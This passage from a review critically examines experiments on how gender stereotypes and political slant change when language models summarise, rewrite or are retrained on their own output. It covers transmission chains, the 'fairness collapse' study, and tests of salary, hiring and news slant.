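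This evidence of acceleration is tentative. The researchers ran the analysis in response to a question raised in peer review. In the pooled data, the gap between matching and contradicting traits was about 0, 4, 4 and 10 points in the four rounds, so the acceleration depends on one large increase in the last round. The alien stereotypes levelled off at about the same point in the chain, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the gender stereotypes would have too. In addition, most participants in the first three experiments were students at one Scottish university.

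### A chatbot summarises a story

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave Kashima's story to the version of ChatGPT that was public in January 2023. The prompt asked it to summarise the story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They then gave it the summary with the same prompt, and did this once more to complete a chain of three steps. They ran five such chains and counted which details survived.

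Averaged over the steps, the summaries kept a larger share of the stereotype-consistent details than of the inconsistent ones, by 5.8 percentage points. This experiment did measure a stereotype, and the direction matches the human result. For example, suppose a story has equal numbers of both kinds of detail, and a summary keeps 30% of the consistent ones and 24% of the inconsistent ones. Consistent details then make up about 56% of those that remain.

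The same study used stories from other human experiments to test other kinds of content, and most of the effects were larger than the one for gender stereotypes. The model kept negative events more often than positive ones, by 11.7 points, and social information more often than other information, by 32.1 points. When it passed on statements about consumer products, it favoured warnings of danger by 52.3 points. Retelling by a model could therefore change the tone and subject of a text more than its gender stereotypes.

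The five chains provide less evidence than five independent tests would, because they all start from one story and pretests had shown that the model's summaries varied little from run to run. The statistical test (p < 0.01) shows that the model reliably favoured the stereotype-consistent details of this story, but not how it would treat other stories. Summaries also tend to keep what the plot needs, and a dinner for the boss may matter more to the plot than drinks with friends. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted plot-relevant and background details separately, so this can be checked, but their main figure averages over them.

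The timing also differed from the human chains. The model favoured consistent details from the first step, with no early advantage for inconsistent ones. Most of the change happened in that step and the summaries then stayed broadly stable, which fits the outcome in which a stereotype grows and immediately plateaus. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce the bias. The plateau may be partly due to the summarising prompt, since a text that is already short leaves little to omit. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest trying prompts that ask a model to elaborate on a story or make it funny.

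They attribute the bias to the training text, arguing that a model has no other source for it. That argument is insufficient for current chatbots, because Gadhia and colleagues found with OLMo 3 that post-training can change a model's gender associations by more than the gender balance of the post-training data would explain.

### Longer chains and open-ended instructions

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains with more varied instructions, but they did not measure stereotypes. They started with 20 human-written texts, chosen to vary widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Each of six models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, released in 2023 and 2024, processed each text for 50 steps. The researchers instructed the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. With five repeats per text, this made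 100 chains for each model and instruction.

The researchers looked for attractors, meaning values towards which chains move from many different starting points. They used the line described earlier, with intercept I and slope s. If s lies between 0 and 1, the attractor has

position = I / (1 − s) and strength = 1 − s

In the earlier example of a pull to a prior, the slope after five rounds is 0.33, so the strength is 0.67, and the position is 90%. At a strength of 1, the starting text would no longer influence the final value.

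Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. In most conditions, texts late in the chain also differed significantly from those after one step, although less often for rephrasing. Summarising also leaves a model relatively little freedom, which may explain why the chatbot summaries of Kashima's story settled so fast.

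If stereotypes follow the same pattern, a new story inspired by an old one would drift further than a paraphrase. A paraphrase of a male nurse's biography has to keep "he", whereas the model can change the pronoun in a new story about a nurse. The toxicity result is no reason to worry less about stereotypes, because the score measures rude and disrespectful language, and a story in which every nurse is "she" can be polite.

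Short tests can also rank models wrongly. When the models wrote text inspired by a given text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Most benchmarks compare models on single answers, so they would not detect this reversal.

The experiments also provide some evidence about what causes the attraction. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B strengthened it for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing. If the cause were sharpening, in which a low temperature favours likely words, a higher temperature should have weakened the attraction. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of a narrow task, which lets the text move further from its source. They also compared the base and post-trained versions of two models and found that post-training shifted the attractors for length and difficulty.

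Describing the results with a single attractor can be misleading. With both Llama models, the texts ended up in two clusters, one positive and one negative. A straight line still gives only one attractor, which may lie between the clusters, where there are few texts. Similarly, if half the chains ended with only female nurses and half with only male nurses, the line could put the attractor at 50% female and hide two strong associations.

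Stability within one chain doesn't prove that there is an attractor either. When Yamakoshi and colleagues ran chains on BERT to reveal its prior, some chains returned the same sentence 5,000 times in a row, so they had to add a small chance of restarting from a blank sentence. Chains from different starting points are therefore better evidence than one chain that has stopped changing.

Drift without retraining also occurs when text alternates with images. Hintze and colleagues (January 2026) built a loop in which one model describes an image and another draws a new image from the description. Over many rounds, the images drifted towards a few generic motifs. The study examined loss of variety and did not measure social stereotypes.

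### Does a model have its own level of bias?

Kattamuri and colleagues measured gender bias directly in a branching chain. They started with 50 short instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. In each of three rounds, Gemma-2-2b-it wrote five new instructions from each one in the previous round, at a temperature of 0.7, so the set grew from 50 to 250, 1,250 and 6,250. The researchers repeated this with low, medium and high bias in the first 50, which they set by mixing 12 female-associated occupations, 12 male-associated ones and 20 neutral topics. They also tested gender-swapping and filtering, but the results here come from the version without either intervention.

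They applied two measures in every round. The word-pair measure is the share of gendered instructions in which a pronoun and an occupation form a stereotyped pair, such as "she" and "nurse". The embedding measure is the share of texts that lie much closer to the average female-associated seed than to the average male-associated one, or the reverse.

| Measure | Starting bias | Seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
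|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | +36% |
| Embedding | Medium | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 | −26% |
| Embedding | High | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 | −26% |
| Word pairs | Low | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 | +71% |
| Word pairs | Medium | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 | +24% |
| Word pairs | High | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 | −1% |

Kattamuri and colleagues estimate that the model's own level of bias, which they call an equilibrium, is about 0.11 to 0.13 on the embedding measure. This would match the theoretical prediction that chains converge to the learner's prior.

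The embedding results only partly fit this account. The low and medium series end near 0.13, but the high series does not. The gap between the high and low series also shrank by 33% in the first round, 18% in the second and 11% in the third, whereas a constant pull towards one level would shrink it by the same proportion each time. The high series could still reach 0.13 after more rounds, or settle above it.

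The word-pair results fit less well. The low series was still rising in the last round, with no clear sign of levelling off, and the medium series overtook the high one, which barely moved. These numbers could reflect a slow approach to a level somewhere above 0.5, since the low and high series moved closer together, but the medium texts would then have started above the model's own level on one measure and below it on the other.

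For the embedding measure, fitting the line used by Perez and colleagues to the three pairs of starting and final values puts the attractor at 0.12, which agrees with the proposed equilibrium. For word pairs, the same method gives 0.64, which is higher than any value in the experiment. Three points are too few for a reliable estimate, and the high series stayed flat, which is evidence against a level as high as 0.64. The data therefore do not identify a common level for word pairs.

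For a third measure, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a gender association from the embeddings and recorded the gap between the predicted probabilities for male and female. The gap was 0.424 for texts with a low starting bias, 0.140 for medium and 0.057 for high, the reverse of the order on the embedding measure. They report no values by round, so it is unclear whether the gap grew.

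The design of the embedding measure could also explain the decline from a high start. The researchers built its reference points from the seed instructions, which are about particular jobs. A text about hospital shifts may count as biased because it resembles the nursing seeds, even if it never mentions a woman. As the model writes new instructions from old ones, the topics probably move away from those jobs, which lowers the score. The word-pair measure uses only gendered instructions, so a change of topic affects it differently.

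Some of the change may also be due to chance. With 50 seeds, a score of 0.080 means four biased texts, and another random draw could easily have contained two or six. The rise from 0.080 to 0.109 corresponds to about one and a half texts in a set of 50. The later sets are much larger, but all their texts descend from the same 50 seeds, so they are not independent. The researchers tested the differences between their interventions for statistical significance, but reported no such test for the changes over the rounds.

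Despite these objections, both of the measures taken in every round show the low and high series closer together after three rounds than at the start. An equilibrium level of bias specific to the model remains plausible, but showing that one exists would require longer chains, several sets of seeds and agreement between measures.

### From one text to a training corpus

All these experiments with language models use the same model throughout, so any attractor belongs to one fixed set of weights. Retraining on the output could move the attractor. If a model that writes "she" for 90% of nurses produced the training data for a successor that writes "she" for 93%, the successor's texts would drift towards a different level. A chain with a fixed model cannot show this shift, however long it is.

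Each step also processes only one text, while a model is trained on a whole corpus. Some stereotypes exist only at the level of the corpus, since one biography of a female nurse is not a stereotype. A model that rephrases each biography faithfully would leave the share of women among nurses unchanged, but a new model trained on those biographies could exaggerate that share when it writes its own. Conversely, a model might alter many individual texts in ways that cancel out across the corpus.

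The human experiments with aliens and faces resemble training more closely in this respect. Each participant learned from a set of examples and then described the whole group. Each was also a new person with roughly the same background knowledge as the last, which corresponds to a restart, and saw only the previous person's answers, which corresponds to replacement. However, the participants had to remember 13 or 16 profiles after studying each for about a minute or less, and they guessed what they couldn't remember. A model fine-tuned on thousands of biographies has far more evidence about the share of women in each occupation. More data per round reduces the influence of a prior, so the four rounds it took for gender stereotypes to re-emerge among students are weak evidence of how many a language model would need.

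## Retraining experiments that measure gender stereotypes

Only two published studies appear to retrain language models on their own output for several rounds and measure gender stereotypes as they go. The more direct is the August 2026 experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, who use the term "fairness collapse" for bias that grows before a model's quality visibly declines.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open base model with half a billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have. The model was first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations. That model then generated a synthetic set of about the same size, the next model was trained on that set, and so on for five rounds.

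The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In the other, it wrote a new biography from a prompt that named an occupation and included three human biographies as examples. The researchers ran each method both with restarts and with continued training, for a total of four versions. All four use replacement, although some human writing enters each round through the openings or the examples.

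The two methods allow different things to change between rounds. A 30-token opening will often contain a name or a pronoun, so the share of women among nurses can barely change. Any drift has to come from what the model then writes about these women and men. With example prompts, the model can choose the person's gender, but the study does not report how many women the model wrote about.

### The overall gap

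The main measure is the equal-opportunity gap, which is based on whether the model chooses a person's true occupation over one fixed alternative. To combine the 28 occupations, the researchers square each gap, average the squares and take the square root. The overall figure therefore gives more weight to large gaps and does not show which gender is at a disadvantage.

| Training text and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
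|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human openings, continued training | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Human openings, restarts | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Example prompts, continued training | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Example prompts, restarts | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only, continued training | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

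All 20 gaps measured after training on synthetic text are larger than the largest gap in the human-text control, though the smallest exceeds it by only 0.27 points. The gap also widened under restarts, so the effect must have come through the text.

It is less clear that the gap keeps growing over generations. With human openings and restarts, the whole increase came in the first round, and later values fluctuated between 14 and 18. With example prompts and restarts, the gap rose more gradually and dipped at the end. With example prompts and continued training, it peaked in the second round and then fell almost back to its starting level. The gap doesn't grow steadily faster in any of the four series.

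Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training amplifies bias more than restarts do. That fits the runs with human openings, where the gap peaked at 20.37 with continued training and 18.34 with restarts. With example prompts, however, the restarts reached a higher peak and ended more than five points above continued training.

Sharpening could explain part of the increase. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. They chose 0.9 after comparing texts generated at several temperatures, because it gave a good balance between variety and similarity to human writing. They did not repeat the retraining at another temperature, so the experiment cannot separate sharpening from other causes.

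### Nurses, attorneys and other occupations

The largest changes for individual occupations come from the run with human openings and continued training. In the table, a negative number means the model recognises women more often than men, and the brackets show the other option the model could choose.

| Occupation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
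| Nurse (physician) | −8.75 | −7.01 | −8.29 | −15.64 | −25.43 | −42.75 |
| Physician (nurse) | 14.79 | 28.95 | 14.79 | 5.06 | 43.73 | 11.75 |
| Attorney (paralegal) | 20.50 | 39.93 | 37.88 | 41.66 | 45.11 | 48.95 |
| Paralegal (attorney) | −21.21 | −14.80 | −23.71 | −17.29 | −22.82 | −26.92 |
| Pastor (teacher) | 43.75 | 45.46 | 37.81 | 36.56 | 35.39 | 42.30 |
| Photographer (filmmaker) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

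The series for physicians suggests that the accelerating pattern for nurses may come from a shift in how often the model gives each answer, rather than from a stronger stereotype. The model chooses between "nurse" and "physician" for both occupations. If its association between nursing and women stays the same but it answers "physician" more often for everyone, it will misclassify more nurses, especially men, and recognise nearly all physicians. The gap will then grow for nurses and shrink for physicians. A shift towards "nurse" has the reverse effect.

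The other runs often show this pattern. With example prompts and restarts, the nurse gap was −18.80 and the physician gap 7.29 in the first round, compared with −5.96 and 51.65 in the fourth. A stronger association between nursing and women should widen both gaps at once. In the run shown in the table, both were wide in the fourth round, but by the fifth the physician gap was smaller than at the start, so a general preference for "physician" probably explains part of the −42.75.

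The change for attorneys is better evidence of a stronger stereotype, because the gap for paralegals also widened between the start and the last round. The model increasingly chose "attorney" for men and "paralegal" for women. Both gaps also widened in the run with example prompts and restarts, ending at 49.72 for attorneys and −34.40 for paralegals. In the other two runs, the attorney gap ended below its starting level, at 12.38 and 0.20.

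Even a little training can change the gap for a single occupation substantially. One round of training on human biographies raised the original Qwen model's attorney gap from −0.06 to 20.50. The researchers report only the overall gap for the control, so we can't tell how much the gaps for nurses or attorneys would have changed with more human text.

The gap did not drift for some occupations. For photographers, it stayed within half a point of zero in all four runs. This may simply mean that the model answered "photographer" whenever it was unsure, since it recognised male filmmakers less and less often compared with female ones. The gap for pastors was the largest at the start and showed no trend in the run above.

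Nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the rise in the sum of squared gaps in this run. Without them, the overall gap would have grown from 13.0 to 15.6 points instead of from 13.2 to 19.4. The change was still fairly broad, since the gap widened for 20 occupations and narrowed for seven. Some of the widening went against the stereotype. Most filmmakers in the dataset are men, yet the model came to recognise female filmmakers 29 points more often than male ones. Because the gaps are squared, this change counts towards the overall figure in the same way as the change for nurses.

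### Does fairness fail before quality?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that the equal-opportunity gap widens before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and that it could serve as an early warning. Results from the first round support the claim about timing. With human openings and continued training, the gap widened by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 points. With restarts, the gap widened by 4.3 points and the MMLU score did not fall.

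In the run with human openings and continued training, the MMLU score fell from 42.14 to 32.08. In the human-text control, which had one fewer round, it fell from 42.14 to 34.57. After equal amounts of training, the scores were 33.82 with synthetic text and 34.57 with human text, so most of the decline came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The later rounds therefore do not show synthetic text damaging fairness first and quality afterwards. The gap in classification, however, widened only with synthetic text.

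Model quality collapsed with example prompts and continued training. The MMLU score dropped to 24.63, about the score from guessing among four answers, and accuracy at recognising occupations fell from 80% to 72%. Meanwhile, the equal-opportunity gap narrowed from 18.82 to 13.45. A developer who checked only the gap in the last round would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. A gap can also shrink because a model has become equally unreliable for women and men.

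The researchers point out that perplexity improved while bias grew. But they measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, which a model normally gets better at predicting, so such an improvement is weak evidence of better quality. In the control, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 12.01 while the MMLU score fell.

The other measures of bias give weaker support for an effect of synthetic text:

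- **Likelihood gap.** With continued training, the average across occupations moved from −0.093 to −0.106. In the human-text control it moved to −0.103. With restarts it stayed between −0.090 and −0.097. The gap therefore seems to grow with the number of training rounds, whoever wrote the text. With human openings, over 80% of its growth came from one occupation, model.
- **CrowS-Pairs.** The gender score shows no steady trend. With human openings and continued training, it ended slightly below its starting level, but only after rising to 61.3% in the first round.
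- **SoFA.** This benchmark compares how likely a model finds the same stereotyped statements when they refer to different groups. Its gender score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 with human openings and continued training, rising in every round. With restarts, it rose in the first round and then fluctuated.

SoFA scores rose more steadily than any other measure in the study, but only under continued training. The researchers report no SoFA or CrowS-Pairs scores for the human-text control, so extra training could have caused much of the SoFA rise, as it apparently did for the likelihood gap.

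### How firm the result is

This model had a larger classification gap after training on synthetic biographies than after training on human ones. That part of the result holds in all four versions of the experiment, including the one with restarts and human openings, where extra training does not complicate the comparison. The result applies to one small model, one English dataset, and a task in which the model picks between two occupations.

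Proskurina and colleagues report one run for each version, with no repeats using different random seeds and no error bars. The lack of repeats matters because the results vary widely. With human openings and restarts, the nurse gap jumped by 41 points between two rounds. The overall gap is steadier because it combines 28 occupations, but it fell by more than three points in one round and rose by more than four in the next. The control varied by less than two points in total, so the difference between synthetic and human text is probably real, but the differences among the four synthetic versions could be due to chance.

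Squaring the gaps creates a further problem, because random errors can raise the overall figure whether they push individual gaps up or down. If synthetic text only made the model's borderline decisions more erratic, the overall gap could rise without any stereotype becoming stronger. In two of the runs, the gaps widened for both attorneys and paralegals, which suggests that the change was more than erratic decisions. Repeated runs would show whether the direction is consistent.

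The control also reuses the same human biographies every round, while the synthetic runs get new text each time, so the two differ in more than who wrote the text. A control with new human biographies each round would be a fairer comparison, although the dataset may not have enough of them for the rarest occupations.

Finally, all the runs start from the same human-trained model, which has a gap of 13.18. None starts with a much wider gap, as the high-bias chains of Kattamuri and colleagues do, so the experiment cannot distinguish unlimited growth from movement towards a level that this model would reach anyway.

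### Salaries and hiring

The second study tests a larger model and asks it to make decisions about people. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters. In each round they sampled 3,600 human biographies from six occupations, with equal numbers of women and men, and mixed them with synthetic ones so that half of the training text was synthetic. Mixing in human text this way is a form of preservation. The prompt for the synthetic biographies asked only for 100 words about someone in a given occupation, without mentioning gender. *Bias Amplification* (2024) reports the number of synthetic rounds as one to five.

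The researchers tested the model by having it identify occupations from biographies, recommend a salary in dollars for a candidate after reading their biography, and choose one of eight names for a job. The eight names included one woman's and one man's name from each of four groups (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). The researchers told the model that all eight candidates had similar qualifications, and repeated the choice 60 times for each occupation with newly drawn names.

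Over the rounds, the recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, so the pay gap widened even though half of the text was human and balanced. The model also became worse at identifying occupations for both genders. The widening pay gap is the clearest sign so far that a loop can strengthen a gender bias that affects a decision, but the experiment has limitations. Li and colleagues present the trends in charts, without a table of values. They describe no control trained for the same number of rounds on human text alone, and they do not say whether each round began from the original model or the previous one. Their statistical tests show that women's and men's salaries differ (p < 0.001), but not that the difference grows from round to round.

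Llama's synthetic text contained more biographies of women than of men in five of the six occupations, including professor and software engineer. Yet after one round of training on such text, the recommended salaries rose more for men than for women. Li and colleagues suspect that the model responded more to the male examples because men are more common in the original training data, but they did not test this.

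The direction of the change also depends on the model. In further tests on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a single round of training on synthetic text raised men's recommended salaries more than women's and reduced the share of women chosen for jobs. The pay gap was generally wider in the larger models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both effects went in the other direction.

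GPT-4o-mini also shifted towards women after Li and colleagues trained it on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. It recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose fewer men. They suggest that earlier training for fairness had made the model favour women, and that its own text then reinforced the preference. This is plausible because Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3, after post-training, assumed people were women more often than expected from US labour statistics, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Training on model outputs could therefore widen a gap in favour of either gender. But GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen and DeepSeek models were retrained for only one round, so it is unknown whether their shifts would continue.

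### Race, religion and nationality

Of these experiments, the hiring test comes closest to measuring stereotypes about ethnicity or nationality. Li and colleagues found that the model chose candidates with Arabic names less and less often over the rounds, and candidates with Spanish names more often. The prompt for the synthetic biographies did not mention culture, so this shift was a side effect of training on text about occupations. The comparison between Arabic and Spanish names is fairly clear, but the experiment cannot reliably separate the Spanish and Portuguese groups because several names, such as Ana, Isabel, Miguel and Pedro, appear on both lists.

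The study also tested cultural bias in other ways, but only after one round. The researchers had Llama answer survey questions in the role of people from the four cultures, and mixed its answers with real ones. When synthetic answers made up 20% or 50% of the training data, the model used more negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names, while stories about characters with Spanish names became less negative. Training on model-written text can therefore affect two groups differently within one round, but the study didn't test whether the difference would grow over further rounds.

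No published experiment appears to follow stereotypes about race or religion in text through several rounds of retraining, although suitable tests exist. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), a study of synthetic training data, used three benchmarks to measure nine kinds of social bias, including race, religion and nationality. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used longer retraining loops with suitable controls, but studied political slant, a preference for non-creative writing, and the difference in accuracy between easy and hard maths problems.

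## Retraining experiments that measure political slant

Three more studies retrain language models on their own output and measure political slant, meaning how far a text leans left or right. They use the same loop as the gender experiments, so their results show how a tendency can change as it passes through training data. But slant is a political position, not a stereotype about a group, so a model can become more right-wing without calling nurses "she" more often.

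Researchers also measure stereotypes and slant differently. Proskurina and colleagues mainly had a model choose between two occupations, while the slant studies have models write open-ended text and then classify it, which is closer to what would end up on the web. But slant has no external benchmark like the census figures for nurses. Two of the studies use the convention that an unbiased model would lean equally often to each side.

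### GPT-2 trained on its own news articles

*Bias Amplification*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025, used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers selected 1,518 articles that US media had published between 2012 and 2018, split equally among outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles, then had it continue 64-token blocks of each one, as Shumailov and colleagues had done with Wikipedia text. They trained the model further on the continuations and repeated this for ten rounds. This is replacement with continued training, although the prompts always came from the human articles.

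In the main version, the model always chose the most likely next token. A classifier then labelled each synthetic article as left, centre or right. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9% were centrist, leaving about 5% on the left. After training on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. It peaked at 67.6% in the sixth synthetic round and then levelled off. The share also rose when the researchers generated text with beam search or by drawing at random from the more likely tokens.

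One example starts from an NBC News article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, which the classifier labeled left-leaning. The first fine-tuned model's version replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants", and the classifier labeled it centrist. Four rounds later, the text described Trump as "a man of action", and the classifier rated it right-leaning with 99.5% confidence. The change in wording shows that political slant and attitudes to a social group can shift together, but the researchers did not count such words across the dataset.

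By the tenth round, the same article consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated. The classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right and less than 1% of leaning left. The classifier was trained on coherent articles by human journalists, so its labels for incoherent text mean little. Some of the measured drift could come from how it responds to such text.

The experiment also lacks a control trained for the same number of rounds on human articles alone. This matters because the first round of fine-tuning, on balanced human text, had already raised the right-leaning share by about seven points. But versions that mixed human articles into every round did not show the same rise, which suggests that the synthetic text caused much of the increase. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that the GPT-2 result left open whether a broad set of other traits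 would grow in the same way.

### Do slant and collapse have separate causes?

In the GPT-2 experiment, the text became more right-leaning and less coherent over the same rounds. The researchers argue that these changes have different causes. Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse partly to sampling error and to models that cannot represent the data exactly. According to *Bias Amplification*, political slant can grow without either cause.

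The argument divides a model's weights into an unbiased part and a biased part. Training changes the weights by subtracting a multiple of the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest. The theory measures how far the gradient points along the biased part:

c = (direction of the biased part) · (gradient)

If c is negative, subtracting the gradient makes the biased part larger. The researchers call this bias projection. The other condition, constraint deficiency, is that nothing in the training objective counteracts the change. Their theorem states that bias grows if and only if both conditions hold. This can happen even when the training data aren't slanted, because weights that produce slant may also help the model predict something else, such as the style of news articles.

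This nearly restates what growth means, since the biased part grows when training pushes it in that direction. A developer cannot use the theorem to predict which data will make c negative. The researchers also have no direct way to divide GPT-2's weights into the two parts, so they did not measure c in the experiment.

They illustrated the theory with a simulation in which each "model" is a probability distribution over a scale from 0 to 1. The true data average 0.5, and an earlier, biased model averages 0.6. In each round, the learner estimates a new distribution from 10,000 samples and gives more weight to values that had high probability under the previous model. Ignoring sampling noise, the average moves from 0.5 to 0.571 in the first round, and then to 0.583, 0.591 and 0.595, approaching 0.6. Without the weighting, the average stays at 0.5.

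Weighting a model's own samples by its own probabilities squares the distribution, which is equivalent to generating text at a temperature of 0.5. From the second round on, the simulation therefore sharpens the distribution. Each round narrows it and trims its tails, which Shumailov and colleagues would call early collapse. The simulation shows that bias can grow without sampling error, but the model's output also loses variety as the bias grows.

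#### The evidence from neurons

The researchers also looked inside GPT-2 for signs that slant and text quality change for separate reasons. They compared 66 versions of the model, from 11 generations of six set-ups, and searched for neurons (individual units of the network) whose changes correlated with changes in slant or quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were linked to slant and 1,033 to quality, including 389 linked to both. They interpret this as evidence that slant and quality involve distinct sets of neurons.

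The overlap is about what chance would produce. If the lists had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of shared neurons would be

3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216 ≈ 364

About 38% of the neurons linked to quality were also linked to slant, slightly more than the 35% of all neurons linked to slant. If the neurons behaved independently, a difference of 25 neurons would be less than two standard deviations. The result is compatible with slant and quality having unrelated causes, but it doesn't suggest that they depend on separate sets of neurons.

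Many of the links may also be accidental. The lists include every neuron with p < 0.05, without a correction for testing thousands of them, so about 460 neurons would appear on each list by chance, nearly half the number linked to quality. The 2024 preprint used a much stricter threshold and found 553 neurons whose weights tracked slant but only one whose weight tracked quality, so the overlap could not be informative there either. A neuron whose weight changes alongside slant does not necessarily cause it.

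An experiment in which slant grows while quality holds steady would be better evidence. *Bias Amplification* also reports a test that started from only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even though every round included some human text, which limits collapse. Experiments with a larger model provide clearer evidence.

### When badly served users leave

A different team, led by Yaxuan Wang, studied a loop that includes a model's users. Suppose a company offers a tool that continues news articles and trains its next model on the results. If the tool works worse for left-leaning writers, some of them stop using it. The next training set then contains fewer continuations of left-leaning articles, so the next model may serve those writers even worse. The researchers call this a self-consuming performative loop, after a branch of machine learning that studies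 predictions that change the data they are about.

No real users took part. The researchers started with 5,000 human examples, 40% of them left-leaning, and lowered the left-leaning share of the prompts in equal steps to 22% over three rounds. They then measured slant on 1,000 other articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The model wrote a 256-token continuation of each article, and a classifier labeled the continuation as left-leaning or right-leaning. The slant score is the proportion of continuations labeled right-leaning, so 0.5 means an even split.

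The prompts became more right-leaning by design, so slant should grow somewhat even without synthetic text. The controls therefore use human-written continuations with the same changing mix. The table gives the slant scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method and text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, synthetic | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| Continued training, human | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
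| Restarts, synthetic | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Restarts, human | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

With continued training, synthetic text raised the score by 15.5 points and human text raised it by 3.9, so about a quarter of the rise also occurred without model-written text. With restarts, the synthetic series ended only 4 points above its control, down from nearly 8 a round earlier. With 1,000 test articles, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the researchers report only one series for each version. The effect of synthetic text under continued training is well beyond that error, but the final difference under restarts is much less certain.

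Sharpening is an unlikely cause because the researchers sampled the training text at a temperature of 1, without excluding unlikely tokens, so generation did not favour the majority. The test, however, used the most likely continuation. If a model becomes only slightly more inclined to continue many evenly balanced articles in a right-leaning way, nearly all of those continuations can switch sides at once. The scores may therefore overstate the change in the text that the model normally samples.

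This experiment also distinguishes slant from collapse more clearly than the neuron counts do. With continued training on synthetic text, coherence, scored from 0 to 3, fell from 2.54 to 2.28 in the first round and stayed near 2.25 in the last two, while slant rose by another eight points over those two rounds. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points over the whole experiment.

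#### How much do the departing users matter?

Wang and colleagues conclude that slant grows faster under continued training when users leave. They base this partly on a comparison with a loop that reuses the same prompts each round. But the loop with departing users also receives new prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of departures. Another version, with new prompts and a constant mix of left and right, allows a cleaner comparison.

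In tests with Llama 2 7B that started with 40% left-leaning examples, the final slant score was 0.706 with reused prompts, 0.740 with departing users and 0.746 with new prompts in a constant mix. The departure of users did not increase the slant in these tests. When only 20% of the first examples leaned left, the score was higher with departing users (0.693) than with a constant mix (0.678). Both differences between departing users and a constant mix are about the size of the measurement error. New prompts may explain more of the faster growth in slant than the departure of users does.

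The runs that began with 20% also started with a higher slant score, 0.642 instead of 0.580, and their scores rose less. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on an unbalanced set already favours the majority, so retraining adds less slant. The same pattern would appear if scores tended towards a common level regardless of where they started.

Text from another developer's model can evidently shift a model's slant too, at least at first. In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on a mixture of its own text and text by Llama-3.1-8B. When half the text came from each model, the slant score rose from 0.616 to 0.718 under continued training. When only a fifth came from Qwen, the score rose from 0.605 to 0.699 in the first round and then fell to 0.674.

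In a preliminary test, the slant score no longer grew when the researchers switched to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They ranked the answers by coherence, regardless of politics. Over three rounds with departing users, the score fell slightly, from 0.631 to 0.613 with continued training and to 0.625 with restarts, and the text became more coherent. Selecting for quality may have excluded some slanted continuations, but the researchers did not test this.

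### Why gaps in accuracy shrank

Wang and colleagues distinguish preference bias, a tendency to favour one kind of content, from disparate bias, a difference in how well a model performs for two groups. Political slant is a preference bias, and it grew, as did a preference for non-creative answers over creative ones. For the creativity test, the researchers rescaled scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to run from 0 to 1, which makes the growth look larger than it was.

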